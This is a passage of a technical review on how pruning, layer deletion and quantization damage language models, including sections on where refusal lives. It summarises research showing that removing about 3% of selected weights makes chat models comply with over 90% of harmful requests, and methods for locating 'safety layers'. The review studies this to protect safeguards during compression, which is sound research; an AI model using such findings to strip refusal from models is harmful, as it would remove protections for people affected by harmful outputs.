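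The last layer matters mainly because of its feed-forward part. Deleting the whole layer raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the attention part raised it to 7.65, and deleting only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward part works together with the output step that follows.

Late layers would have low Block Influence even in an untrained network. Most current models normalize the stream before each layer reads it, so a layer's addition doesn't grow as the stream does. Men and colleagues show that, before training, the length of the stream grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ell}$. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the cosine between the stream before and after the layer is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$. Block Influence would then be 0.106 at $\ell = 4$ and 0.016 at $\ell = 30$, although both layers add vectors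 of the same length. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a layer does nothing useful, and only deleting the layer can test whether that is true.

### Knowledge, reasoning and summaries

Deleting about a quarter of the layers left the four models with 85 to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks, but the losses were very uneven. The table shows scores before and after deletion on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and XSum (writing one-sentence summaries).

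| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan-2-13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

With some of its layers deleted, Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its exam score but could no longer write summaries. In a copy of the model quantized with GPTQ, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score stayed at about 43. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss severe damage to the text a model writes. Men and colleagues replaced the deleted layers with small feed-forward modules and trained the result on 50 billion tokens, but the score on XSum, a summarization test, recovered only to 4.9.

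Gromov and colleagues found that, with healing, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat as they deleted layers, then dropped sharply to chance once they had removed about 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. In Llama-2-70B, however, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall with the first deletions. Gromov and colleagues infer that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

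Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as a pruned model writes a long answer. But when Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy was still robust to pruning. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the 13-billion-parameter models in the table kept 60 to 75% of their XSum scores. Neither group measured refusal, so a layer that can be removed without hurting MMLU accuracy may still be needed for refusal.

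Later work suggests that the choice of layers matters more for heavy pruning than for light pruning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares choosing layers by cosine similarity with choosing them by their measured effect on task accuracy. After deleting 25% of the layers and healing, models kept 60.5% of normalized performance with the accuracy-based choice and 59.6% with the cosine-based choice, and a random choice was competitive. At 50%, the figures were 42.2% for accuracy, 31.2% for cosine and 20.5% for random deletion.

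Block Influence, the cosine-based score, remains useful and takes little compute. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), it ranked layers for deletion better than a score based on each layer's effect on the network's effective depth. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the spare capacity in deep layers. Many attention heads there attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and removing these heads barely changes accuracy.

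But redundancy may not be a fixed property of a layer. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that changing the calibration objective can substantially change which layers look redundant in Llama and Qwen models.

### Weights that refusal depends on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied individual weights instead of whole layers. They scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat for their importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. They isolated the weights that mattered for refusal but not for general ability, which were about 3% of the total. A similar analysis split each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and isolated about 2.5% of them.

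Removing either set raised the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse from zero to over 90%, with little loss of general ability. Two comparisons make it less likely that just any deletion would have had the same effect. Wei and colleagues report that their selection separated refusal from general ability better than taking the weights or attention heads most closely associated with safety. Removing the weights that mattered least for refusal made the models slightly more resistant to jailbreaks.

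Their measures of damage leave some doubt about how clean this separation is. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so garbled text would count as compliance. They measured general ability by accuracy on six tasks with fixed answer options. As the XSum results show, a model can do well on such tasks and still write badly.

The 3% figure is also weak evidence about which layers are critical. Wei and colleagues compared weights only within the same row of a matrix and took the same share of candidates from every row before excluding those important for general ability, so the method itself spreads the candidates across the network. Protecting these weights also may not protect refusal. When the researchers froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the model, refusals survived only if the changes were minor. Fine-tuning can adjust other weights to bypass the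 frozen ones, which rounding cannot do, but the result suggests that refusal also depends on weights outside the isolated set.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) prunes whole layers to identify "safety layers", which strongly influence replies to harmful and jailbreak prompts. Other researchers use "safety layers" for layers they identify from activations. The paper reports that some layers give refusal words a relatively high probability, and that not all layers contain the information that leads to a harmful reply. Its defence, LED, edits selected layers to strengthen refusal. The paper cites earlier evidence that early layers are crucial for resisting attacks. If that holds generally, deleting late layers might damage summaries more than refusals, but this needs a direct test.

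### Pruning that adapts to the prompt

Dynamic pruning decides which parts of a model to skip while it is running. This can save computation with less loss of accuracy than removing the same parts for every prompt, but it may also skip channels needed for refusal when a harmful request arrives. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, modified an existing method, Probe Pruning, to reduce this risk. Their version, AAPP, works as follows:

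1. It runs a small sample of the prompt's tokens a few layers ahead.
2. It compares the resulting activations with stored records from benign and harmful prompts.
3. If the activations look more like the harmful record, it reserves space for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.
4. It fills the remaining space with the channels that Probe Pruning rates as most important.

For example, in a matrix with 1,000 input channels and a pruning ratio of 0.3, AAPP keeps 700 channels. By default it reserves up to 300 of these for safety. (The printed formula would trigger the reservation when a prompt looks more like the safe record, which is probably a sign error.)

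At this ratio, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of test prompts with AAPP, 38% with Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. The 50% improvement reported in the paper is the relative difference between 57% and 38%. For Gemma-3-12B, the relative gain was 13%. The paper lists Llama a second time with a gain of 37%, which presumably belongs to Qwen2.5-14B.

Refusing more often explained only part of the improvement. Patel and colleagues measured accuracy against the unpruned model on harmful and harmless prompts, and it rose from 62.4% to 74.1% in Llama and from 82.0% to 85.8% in Qwen. The share of harmful prompts that Llama accepted fell from 31.3% to 25.4%, although the paper's text gives 35.3% and 21.6%.

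These results show that the choice of channels affects refusal at a fixed amount of computation, but not that the reserved channels carry the refusal itself. A channel may be active on harmful prompts because it represents their topic or style, and the experiment had no control that reserved random channels for the same prompts. It also left the first six and last three layers unpruned, so it doesn't rank those layers.

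### Compensation and unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a component can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda studied it as self-repair in 2024. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured it on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The paper tracked how far the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

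Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, raise the score of the right name, and copy-suppression heads lower it. Suppose that removing retrieval heads takes away a direct contribution $D$. The actual fall in the margin is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ is the net change in what all other heads and feed-forward parts contribute, and $N$ is a usually small effect of the final normalization. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.51 from $B$ and 0.32 from $R$.

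Gupta and colleagues then did about the same amount of direct damage to six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. They repeated the test while holding the main compensating heads at their original outputs.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
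| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that had supported the right answer raised the margin slightly. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads were useless. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 68% of the removed contribution showed up as a loss at the output.

Quantization had a similar effect. When Gupta and colleagues rounded only the retrieval heads to 4 bits, the share of the direct loss that reached the output was 55% in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. In OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Pruning results were less consistent. When the researchers removed half of all eligible heads, repair declined with model size if those heads included many retrieval heads, but showed no clear trend if the heads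 were chosen at random.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Gromov and colleagues that larger models generally tolerated losing a larger share of their layers. Gromov and colleagues measured how many layers a model could lose before its exam scores collapsed, while Gupta and colleagues measured recovery on one task after a fixed loss. A large model could have more layers that it doesn't need for an exam and still recover less when it loses a component that it does need for a task.

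Gupta and colleagues studied attention heads on one simple task, so refusal may behave differently. If refusal has similar backups, the effect of deleting one layer would understate that layer's role, as a single-layer scan can. They also left the copy-suppression heads intact in all their experiments, so their figures may overstate how much repair would remain in a fully compressed model.

Deletion can also make a layer look more important than it is. When layer $\ell$ is missing, layer $\ell+1$ receives $h_\ell$ instead of $h_{\ell+1}$, an input unlike those it received in training. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from losing what layer $\ell$ computed.

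Healing gives an idea of how large this part can be. Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last. MMLU accuracy fell quickly towards chance without healing, but with healing it nearly matched that of models pruned by angular distance. The fine-tuning used at most 328 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the 2 trillion or more that Llama 2 was originally trained on, so it probably repaired the mismatch rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Healing is harder to use in a study of refusal because fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken a chat model's safeguards, as Wei and colleagues note.

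### From deletion to rounding

At the same nominal reduction in size, rounding weights usually does less harm than deleting them. Ma and colleagues compared several causes of "model hemorrhage", their term for the loss of performance or robustness after a model is changed, in Llama-2-7B. Rounding to 4 bits gave a perplexity of 5.5 to 5.8, depending on the method. Setting 70% of the weights to zero gave 15.9 with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights, and 57.2 with Wanda, which does not. The pruning and rounding tests seem to have used slightly different baselines, but that cannot explain gaps this large.

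The errors from deleting a layer and from rounding its weights can also differ in direction. In the error formula for the residual stream, deleting layer $\ell$ sets $\Delta u_\ell = -f_\ell(h_\ell)$, so the error is as large as the layer's contribution and points in the opposite direction. Rounding keeps most of the contribution and adds an error that can point in other directions.

How much smaller that error is depends on the bit width. For a group of 128 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. The symmetric rounding formula then gives roughly these results:

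| Bits | Weights rounded to zero | Typical error relative to typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 36% | 27% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |

Deletion may be a reasonable guide to which layers will fail at 2 bits, where this kind of rounding is close to pruning, but it is a much poorer guide at 4 bits.

Suppose a model refuses a request by a margin of 0.5. Layer A contributes 1.0 to this margin, and rounding the layer shifts the margin by at most 0.1. Layer B contributes nothing to the margin, but it handles large activations, and rounding it can shift the margin by 0.8. If we ignore compensation by the remaining layers and any mismatch in the inputs they receive, only deleting A would end the refusal. But B needs more bits, because rounding it can shift the margin by enough to end the refusal, while rounding A cannot.

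Deleting layers can also change how well the remaining ones tolerate rounding. When Men and colleagues rounded Llama-2-7B to 4 bits, its MMLU score fell by 0.5 points, from 45.4 to 44.9. When they first deleted nine layers, rounding lowered the score by 2.8 points, from 44.0 to 41.2. They nonetheless describe layer removal and quantization as orthogonal, meaning that engineers can combine them freely.

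## Restoring precision to one layer at a time

A restoration test starts with a fully compressed model and restores precision to one layer. This is closer than a single-layer scan to the choice an engineer faces, because nearly every layer of the finished model will be compressed and only a few can have extra bits.

For a score $M$ where higher is better, the recovery from raising layer $\ell$ from 4 to 8 bits is

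$$R_\ell = \frac{M(\theta_4^{\ell\to 8}) - M(\theta_4)}{M(\theta_8) - M(\theta_4)}$$

Here $\theta_4$ is a copy of the model with every layer at 4 bits, $\theta_8$ is a copy with every layer at 8 bits, and $\theta_4^{\ell\to 8}$ is the 4-bit copy with only layer $\ell$ raised to 8 bits. If the 4-bit copy scores 40, the 8-bit copy scores 60, and raising one layer brings the score to 45, that layer's recovery is 5/20, or 25%.

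### When scans and restoration tests disagree

Suppose a model scores 60% on a task when the layers it needs are intact and 40% when they are not. Only layers A and B are involved.

| | Task needs both layers | Either layer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 60% | 60% |
| Only A compressed | 40% | 60% |
| Only B compressed | 40% | 60% |
| Both compressed | 40% | 40% |

If the task needs both layers, a scan ranks both at the top, but restoring either one alone leaves the score at 40%. An engineer who ran only the restoration test would conclude that neither layer matters. If either layer alone is enough for the task, the scan detects neither, and restoring either one recovers the full score.

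Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as AND and OR gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another. They advise testing in both directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) supports that advice, on the grounds that a component can be sufficient to change a behaviour without being necessary for it.

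A compromise is the Shapley value, the average damage from compressing a layer across all possible orders of compressing the layers. In both columns of the table, compressing A does 20 points of damage in one order and none in the other, so its Shapley value is 10. *CoopQ* (2025) estimates these values by quantizing a model's layers progressively. Shapley values always add up to the total damage, but they no longer distinguish the two columns. They are also slow to estimate. According to *SaturQ* (Hill, 2026), CoopQ had to measure 2,410 partly quantized versions of one 30-billion-parameter model.

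Hill's own results show how far apart the two tests can be. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, the damage from quantizing each of 24 units separately added up to 5.9 and 3.5 times the sum of their Shapley values. (A unit here is a module or a group of modules.) Hill explains this by saturation, meaning that a badly damaged model has less left to lose. If $S$ is the set of quantized units, the predicted damage is

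$$f(S) = c\left(1 - \prod_{i \in S}(1-a_i)\right)$$

where $c$ is the most damage possible and $a_i$ is the share of the remaining headroom that unit $i$ removes. Take 48 units with $a_i = 0.05$. Quantizing one unit of an intact model does damage of $0.05c$. Restoring one unit of the fully quantized model recovers $0.05 \times 0.95^{47}c$, or about $0.0045c$, which is 11 times less. Every unit then looks unimportant in a restoration test, although restoring all 48 would recover $0.91c$.

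Saturation seems to come from rounding activations. When Hill rounded only the weights of three smaller Qwen models, the sum of the separate damages predicted the damage of other combinations with a median error of 7 to 21%. Scans and restoration tests should therefore agree better when only the weights are quantized.

In *Beyond Bitwidth*, Han (2026) found an imbalance in the other direction, even with only the weights quantized. Han quantized Qwen3-8B to 4 bits and returned its 144 modules to 16 bits one at a time, counting matrices that run together as one module. Han measured the share of the original model's correct answers that the compressed model also got right. On Korean questions, the separate gains added up to 7.6 times the gain from restoring all the modules together. This looks like the case where restoring either layer is enough, but noise could also produce it, because all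 144 gains use the same baseline. If the baseline score were one point too low by chance, every gain would be one point too high and their sum 144 points too high, more than any joint gain could be.

### Three hypotheses about the location of damage

In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested nine models from four families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They rounded all weights to 4 bits, using round-to-nearest with one scale per row, then restored one layer at a time to 8 bits. They scored the models by averaging results over 22 tasks, with 200 samples each, covering reading comprehension, common sense, factual knowledge and formal puzzles. Llama-3-8B scores 0.456 at 4 bits and 0.561 at 8 bits. Restoring only layer 1 recovers 43.7% of the difference, raising the score to about 0.50.

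They used these recoveries to test three ideas about where precision should matter. Each idea comes with a cheap way of finding the place.

**Task circuits.** Rounding might hurt a task by disturbing the attention heads that the model uses for it. For each task, Hu and Ramachandran recorded how far every head's activation departs from its average over all tasks. They compared this profile $c$ before and after rounding:

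$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos(c_{16\text{-bit}},\, c_{4\text{-bit}})$$

Tasks that drift more should then lose more accuracy. Across 198 pairs of task and model, the correlation between drift and accuracy loss was 0.38. Controlling for the model and the type of task reduced it to 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.20, so most of the original correlation came from differences between models and between types of task.

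This test compares tasks, not layers, so it doesn't show that restoring the layers with the most drift would fail. The size of the change in head activations, rather than its direction, did predict losses under the same controls.

Activation patching can show which layers a prediction depends on. In these models, it identified the feed-forward parts of the first and last layers. Restoring precision to those two layers recovered 55.5% of the loss in Mistral-7B, 21.6% in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3% in OpenLLaMA-3B, but at most 13% in the other six models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it made the score slightly worse.

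Restoring the first and last layers of Llama-3-8B together recovered only 2.2% of its lost accuracy. This is surprising because in the scan by Wang and colleagues, rounding the last layer more than doubled the same model's perplexity. The two studies used different measures, bit widths and granularities, so they don't allow a clean comparison of scanning with restoring. But an engineer who protected the last layer because of the scan would have gained almost nothing in the restoration experiment.

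**Weight statistics.** Hu and Ramachandran also used the standard deviation of each layer's weights to pick the two layers that looked most fragile. In all three Llama-3 models, the pair included layer 1, the best layer to restore, and restoring the pair recovered 37 to 46% of the loss. Restoring the pair chosen this way recovered 6.6% in Qwen3-1.7B and nothing in Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B.

Reconstruction error was also a poor guide to which layers mattered in Qwen3-8B. The three layers that together recovered nearly all of the accuracy accounted for only about 7% of the total rounding error. Hu and Ramachandran did not test Hessian scores, so their result is not evidence against those scores.

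### How many layers it takes

The table shows the best layer to restore in each model and the share of the loss that restoring it recovers. The last column shows the largest share of the damage that Hu and Ramachandran attribute to any single layer. That layer may differ from the best one to restore.

| Model | Best layer to restore | Recovery | Largest single-layer damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 0–31 | 50.9% | 43.9% |
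| Llama-3-8B | 1 of 0–31 | 43.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 of 0–35 | 39.7% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 of 0–27 | 36.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 0–15 | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 0–27 | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 6 of 0–25 | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 of 0–27 | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 of 0–23 | 3.9% | 13.4% |

According to the paper's main text, no single layer accounts for more than about 44%, which seems to contradict the 50.9% for Mistral. But the 44% appears to be the damage figure, 43.9%, and not a limit on recovery.

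Hu and Ramachandran found that the best layer to restore is the same in all three Llama-3 models, although they have 16, 28 and 32 layers. The pattern does not carry over to other families. In Qwen3 the best layer moves from layer 0 to 2 to 4 as the model grows, and in Mistral it is the last layer. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral's critical layer was layer 3 in their refusal scan, but they rounded the cache instead of the weights.

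Hu and Ramachandran next ranked the layers by how much of the loss each recovered when restored alone, then restored them cumulatively. On average, recovering 50% of the loss required restoring 20% of the layers, recovering 75% required 49%, and recovering 90% required 73%. In a 32-layer model, that would be about 6, 16 and 23 layers. They call the damage diffuse, which is fair in the sense that protecting two or three layers would not fix a model. But the damage is far from evenly spread, because if every layer contributed equally, recovering half the loss would require half the layers instead of a fifth.

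*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports similar figures for document retrieval. The study chose layers with a single-layer scan at 3 bits rather than by restoring precision, measuring how much rounding each layer changed the gap between the scores of the top two documents. It then gave more bits to the layers that changed the gap most. At an average of 3.5 bits, the six models achieved 68 to 85% of the improvement they would have gained from going from 3 bits to 4.

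Qwen3-8B is the exception. Restoring layer 4 recovers 39.7% of its loss, restoring layers 4 and 2 together recovers 88.2%, and adding layer 6 brings the total to 102.2%. Layers are ranked by their separate recoveries, so layer 2 alone can't have recovered more than layer 4, and the pair would have reached at most 79% if the two recoveries added up. The excess is small compared with the variation between samples, but it suggests that restoring one layer makes restoring the other more effective, as happens when a task needs both. In five other models, the recovery from a pair was within 10% of the sum.

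There is some reason to doubt this exception. Qwen3-8B scored 0.411 at full precision, lower than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B (0.442), but its 4-bit GPTQ copy scored 0.470. Hu and Ramachandran attribute the odd ordering to the small sample, and the recoveries were similar in three different samples of questions. Even so, it is hard to measure damage from compression on a model whose score rises this much when compressed.

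The average over 22 tasks could also hide concentrated damage. Suppose each task depended on a different layer. Restoring any single layer would then repair only one task, and the average would make the damage look diffuse. Han's results give some evidence for this concern. The ranking of modules by how much restoring them helped Korean questions had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with the ranking for reasoning questions, and 0.26 with a different 4-bit format. Refusal is a single behaviour, so it may be more or less concentrated than general accuracy, but Hu and Ramachandran did not measure it.

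### Spending 0.146 bits per weight

If only a few extra bits are available, an engineer can raise some layers to 8 bits or use finer scales in every layer. Hu and Ramachandran compared these options using the same number of extra bits. With one scale per row, a 4-bit weight takes 4.01 bits including its share of the scale. With a scale for every 128 weights, it takes 4.156 bits, so the finer scales add 0.146 bits per weight.

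Raising one of $n$ equal layers from 4 to 8 bits adds an average of $4/n$ bits per weight. The same budget therefore pays for

$$k = \frac{0.146}{4/n} = 0.0365\,n$$

layers, or 1.17 in a 32-layer model. Since nobody can restore 1.17 layers, Hu and Ramachandran interpolated between whole numbers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so $k$ is 1.31. Its recovery is 39.7% with one layer and 88.2% with two, which gives $39.7 + 0.31 \times 48.5$, or about 55%.

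| Model | Layers the budget buys | Recovery from restoring them | Recovery from finer scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.17 | 44.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.31 | 54.9% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.17 | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.02 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 17.2% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.02 | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 3.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.02 | 4.8% | 33.4% |

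Finer scales did better in all eight models, by 21 to 52 points. OpenLLaMA is missing because one of its matrix dimensions isn't divisible by 128. When the tasks were resampled, the 95% interval for the advantage excluded zero in every model except Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The restored layers even had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and Ramachandran chose them using the same questions they used to measure recovery. Han's experiments show how misleading this can be. On the development questions, a version of Qwen3-8B with some modules at 8 bits and the rest at 4 kept 92.6% of the original's correct answers, against 90.9% for a plain 4-bit version. On new questions, the plain version did better, keeping 90.0% against 89.1% for the mixed one.

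For seven of the eight models, the result does not depend on exactly how bits are counted. Restoring layers would take 5.16 to 6.33 bits per weight to match the finer scales, instead of 4.156. Qwen3-8B is the exception, needing only 4.206. Restoring its three best layers adds 0.33 bits per weight and recovers the whole loss, so an engineer who knew those layers and had a slightly larger budget would do better to restore them than to use finer scales.

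The bigger limitation is that Hu and Ramachandran start from one scale per row, which is coarse. Common 4-bit formats already use much smaller groups, such as the groups of 64 in the default format that Kaya tested. An engineer who starts with one of these formats already has most of the gain. Going from one scale per row to groups of 128 raised the average score by 0.095, and replacing plain rounding with GPTQ or AWQ added only about 0.02 more. Hu and Ramachandran did not test whether further bits should go to even smaller groups or to chosen layers. They also tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

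### Corrections for one language

Instead of giving a layer more bits, an engineer can leave it compressed and add a small correction to its output. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, did this for languages other than English, which suffer more when the calibration text for GPTQ is all English. At 3 bits, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B rose by a factor of 1.35 on English text and 4.37 on Arabic. Thomas added a trained term to every linear module:

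$$\hat y = W_q x + \tfrac{1}{r}\,A B x$$

$W_q$ is the compressed matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank $r = 2$, trained separately for each language on 256 samples of text. Each language's pair adds 0.12% to the number of parameters.

Across eight languages, the corrections reversed an average of 64% of the increase in perplexity in Qwen2.5-3B and 69% in Llama-3.2-3B. They recovered much less of the lost accuracy on exam questions, 28% in Qwen and 17% in Llama. Thomas suspected that the reason was the depth of the modules with the largest output errors. These modules are in layers 18 to 30 of 36 in Qwen, but in layers 7 to 14 of 28 in Llama, where many later layers receive the distorted output.

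To test this, Thomas trained corrections for only the first or the second half of the layers, in four languages. In Llama, correcting the first half recovered about 10 points more perplexity than correcting every layer, and 43 points more than correcting the second half. But correcting every layer recovered more exam accuracy, 17% compared with 9.5% for the first half, so the best depth for a correction seems to depend on the measure. In Qwen, correcting every layer gave the best perplexity.

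The reversal in Llama may be smaller than it looks. The 17% is an average over all eight languages, while Thomas describes the half-depth corrections as covering four. In Japanese, one of the four, correcting every layer recovered only about 13% of the lost accuracy. The perplexity figures are also inconsistent. With every layer corrected, Llama recovers 76.4% of its lost perplexity on Chinese in one table and 21.8% in another, and Thomas does not explain the difference. The proposed mechanism also fits the results poorly, because if early errors held accuracy back, correcting the early layers should have helped accuracy as well.

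Correcting only layers 7 to 14 of Llama, where the errors were largest, recovered 37% of the lost perplexity, while correcting every layer recovered 45%. Doubling the rank of the corrections to layers 7 to 14 made no difference. Like the weight statistics that Hu and Ramachandran tested, the size of a layer's error poorly predicted whether correcting that layer would help.

### Restoring attention heads

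Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rotated a model's activations to spread outliers across the channels, rounded them to 4 bits, and then restored precision to individual attention heads. One of their tests gives the model 16 random pairs of tokens and has it complete one pair. Another, called induction, requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

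The heads were ranked on 500 examples and recovery was measured on 500 others, which avoids the selection problem in the layer rankings. Restoring the top 30 heads together, out of between 448 and 1,152 in each model, recovered 71% of the loss on the pairs test in Qwen3-4B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and 59% in Qwen3-1.7B. When the 12 highest-ranked heads were restored one at a time, the number that recovered any of the loss was 0 in Qwen3-4B, 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. For induction, the numbers were 7, 10 and 11, in the same order.

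Restoring parts of a compressed model separately can therefore reveal the damage to one behaviour but miss the damage to another, even when the model and the compression are the same. On the pairs test, restoring one head at a time would have made it look as if the heads hardly matter.

This experiment restores a head by replacing its output with the output from the uncompressed model. In the notation for layers, this replaces $\hat f(\hat h)$ with $f(h)$, which removes both the head's own rounding error and the error it inherits from its input. Raising the head's precision removes only the rounding error, giving $f(\hat h)$, because the input still comes from compressed layers.

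When Sathyanarayanan and Xu kept the top 30 heads at 8 bits, the models regained about 20 to 30% of their lost accuracy on the pairs test. Keeping only the top 10 at 8 bits recovered 23 to 34%. Ten heads account for less than 1% of the computation, so this would be an efficient repair if the gains carried over to real tasks. But none of the versions with 8-bit heads changed scores on two sets of factual questions or on questions about long documents by more than the margin of error. Sathyanarayanan and Xu attribute this to the loss of stored facts, which better retrieval from the context can't restore. That makes sense for the factual questions, but it doesn't explain the lack of improvement on long documents, where the model has to find the answers in the context.

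## Locating refusal in uncompressed models

Scans and restoration tests require many compressed versions of a model and, for refusal, thousands of judged replies. An engineer could avoid most of that work by finding the layers responsible for refusal in the original model and protecting them from the start. Wei and colleagues looked for refusal by removing weights. Other researchers have compared activations, copied weights between models, computed gradients of a safety score, or decoded words from intermediate layers. Most of them wanted to keep models safe during fine-tuning, so the layers they found may not be the ones that compression damages.

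### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety layers" for a run of layers that separates harmful from harmless requests. They put every request into a template that ends with the same words, so the last token's vector is identical for all requests when it enters layer 0. Any later difference in that vector must come from what attention has moved into it from the request.

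At each layer $\ell$, they compared the angles between these last-token vectors:

$$g_\ell = \mathrm{avg}\left[\angle(v_\ell^{\,n}, v_\ell^{\,m}) - \angle(v_\ell^{\,n}, v_\ell^{\,n'})\right]$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are harmless requests and $m$ is a harmful one. If two harmless requests are typically 30° apart and a harmless and a harmful one 42° apart, the gap is 12°. Li and colleagues drew random pairs 500 times from 100 requests of each kind. In four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2B), the gap is almost zero in the first few layers, widens in the middle and then levels off. There is no gap in the base versions of the two Llama models and Gemma, which have had no chat training; Phi-3 has no public base version. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment training creates the safety layers.

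The gap may come more from preparing a refusal than from recognizing harm. A chat model opens nearly all its refusals the same way, which could by itself draw the vectors of harmful requests together and away from those of other requests. A base model might still represent harmfulness along a few directions, which would barely change an angle computed over thousands of coordinates.

The angles give only a rough range of layers, so the next stage adjusts its ends:

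1. Take the initial range from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off.
2. Count how many of 721 harmless but alarming requests, such as "How to kill the process", the unmodified model refuses.
3. Multiply the weights in the range by a factor $\alpha$ slightly above 1, and count again. Move the upper end of the range up and down, and keep the position that gives the most refusals.
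4. Do the same with the lower end.

If a model already refuses many of these harmless requests, $\alpha$ can be below 1, and the goal is to find the layer range that gives the fewest refusals. Li and colleagues use harmless requests because harmful ones don't distinguish the ranges well. For example, multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B by 1.2 cut the number of AdvBench requests it answered from 29 to 9, and starting from layer 6 also gave 9.

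The table shows the search in two models. Without scaling, Llama-2-7B refuses 169 of the harmless requests and Phi-3-mini refuses 270.

| Llama-2-7B (α = 1.15) | Refusals | Phi-3-mini (α = 0.8) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 11–13 | 209 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 11–14 | 190 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 11–15 | 149 |
| 9–15 | 218 | 11–16 | 181 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 11–17 | 189 |
| 8–14 | 263 | 13–15 | 237 |
| 7–14 | 268 | 12–15 | 182 |
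| 6–14 | 297 | 11–15 | 149 |
| 5–14 | 189 | 10–15 | 177 |
| 4–14 | 202 | 9–15 | 163 |

The final ranges are layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

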